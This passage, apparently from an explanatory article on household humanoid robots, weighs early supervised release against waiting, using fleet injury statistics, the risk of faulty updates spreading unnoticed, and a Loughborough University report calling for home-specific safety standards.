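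1X is also releasing the robot in stages, starting with US customers. Deliveries elsewhere will begin in 2027 at the earliest. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has presented the first shipments as an experiment in which customers help the robots learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Owners can decline to share their data.

### Releasing robots early or waiting

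The main argument for early, supervised release is that laboratories can't reproduce the variety of real homes. Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 showed that training on data from many environments can help substantially, and every kitchen adds new cups, lighting and clutter. Deployment could also provide evidence about rare events. If a robot does 200 tasks a day, it would take about 2.2 million tasks without an injury to show with 95 percent confidence that it injures someone less than once in ten years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do that many tasks in eleven days, compared with 30 years for a single robot.

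A fleet provides that evidence only if someone learns of the harm, and it spreads mistakes just as quickly. If 1,000 robots each serve five drinks a day and a faulty update makes them contaminate one drink in ten, they will contaminate about 500 drinks on the first day. Owners may report broken cups, but they are unlikely to notice and report a robot's finger in the water. Supervision that records only whether tasks were completed would miss this too.

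The case for waiting also depends on who is near the robot. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* warns that standards for industrial and hospital robots don't adequately cover homes with children, pets and untrained users. The report behind it recommends safety standards designed for homes and enforced through national law and certification. A visiting child has not agreed to take part in an experiment, even if the robot's buyer has. Waiting also has drawbacks, particularly for people who need help at home, and the humanoid standard now in preparation won't cover households.

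The argument for early release is strongest for chores such as folding towels, where the usual failure is a crumpled towel that the owner can see. It is much weaker for serving food or handing over knives, because one unacceptable run can hurt someone and may still be scored as a success. Before a company lets a robot do such tasks alone, it would need to measure how often the robot does them acceptably, in homes like those of its customers and over far more than 20 runs.
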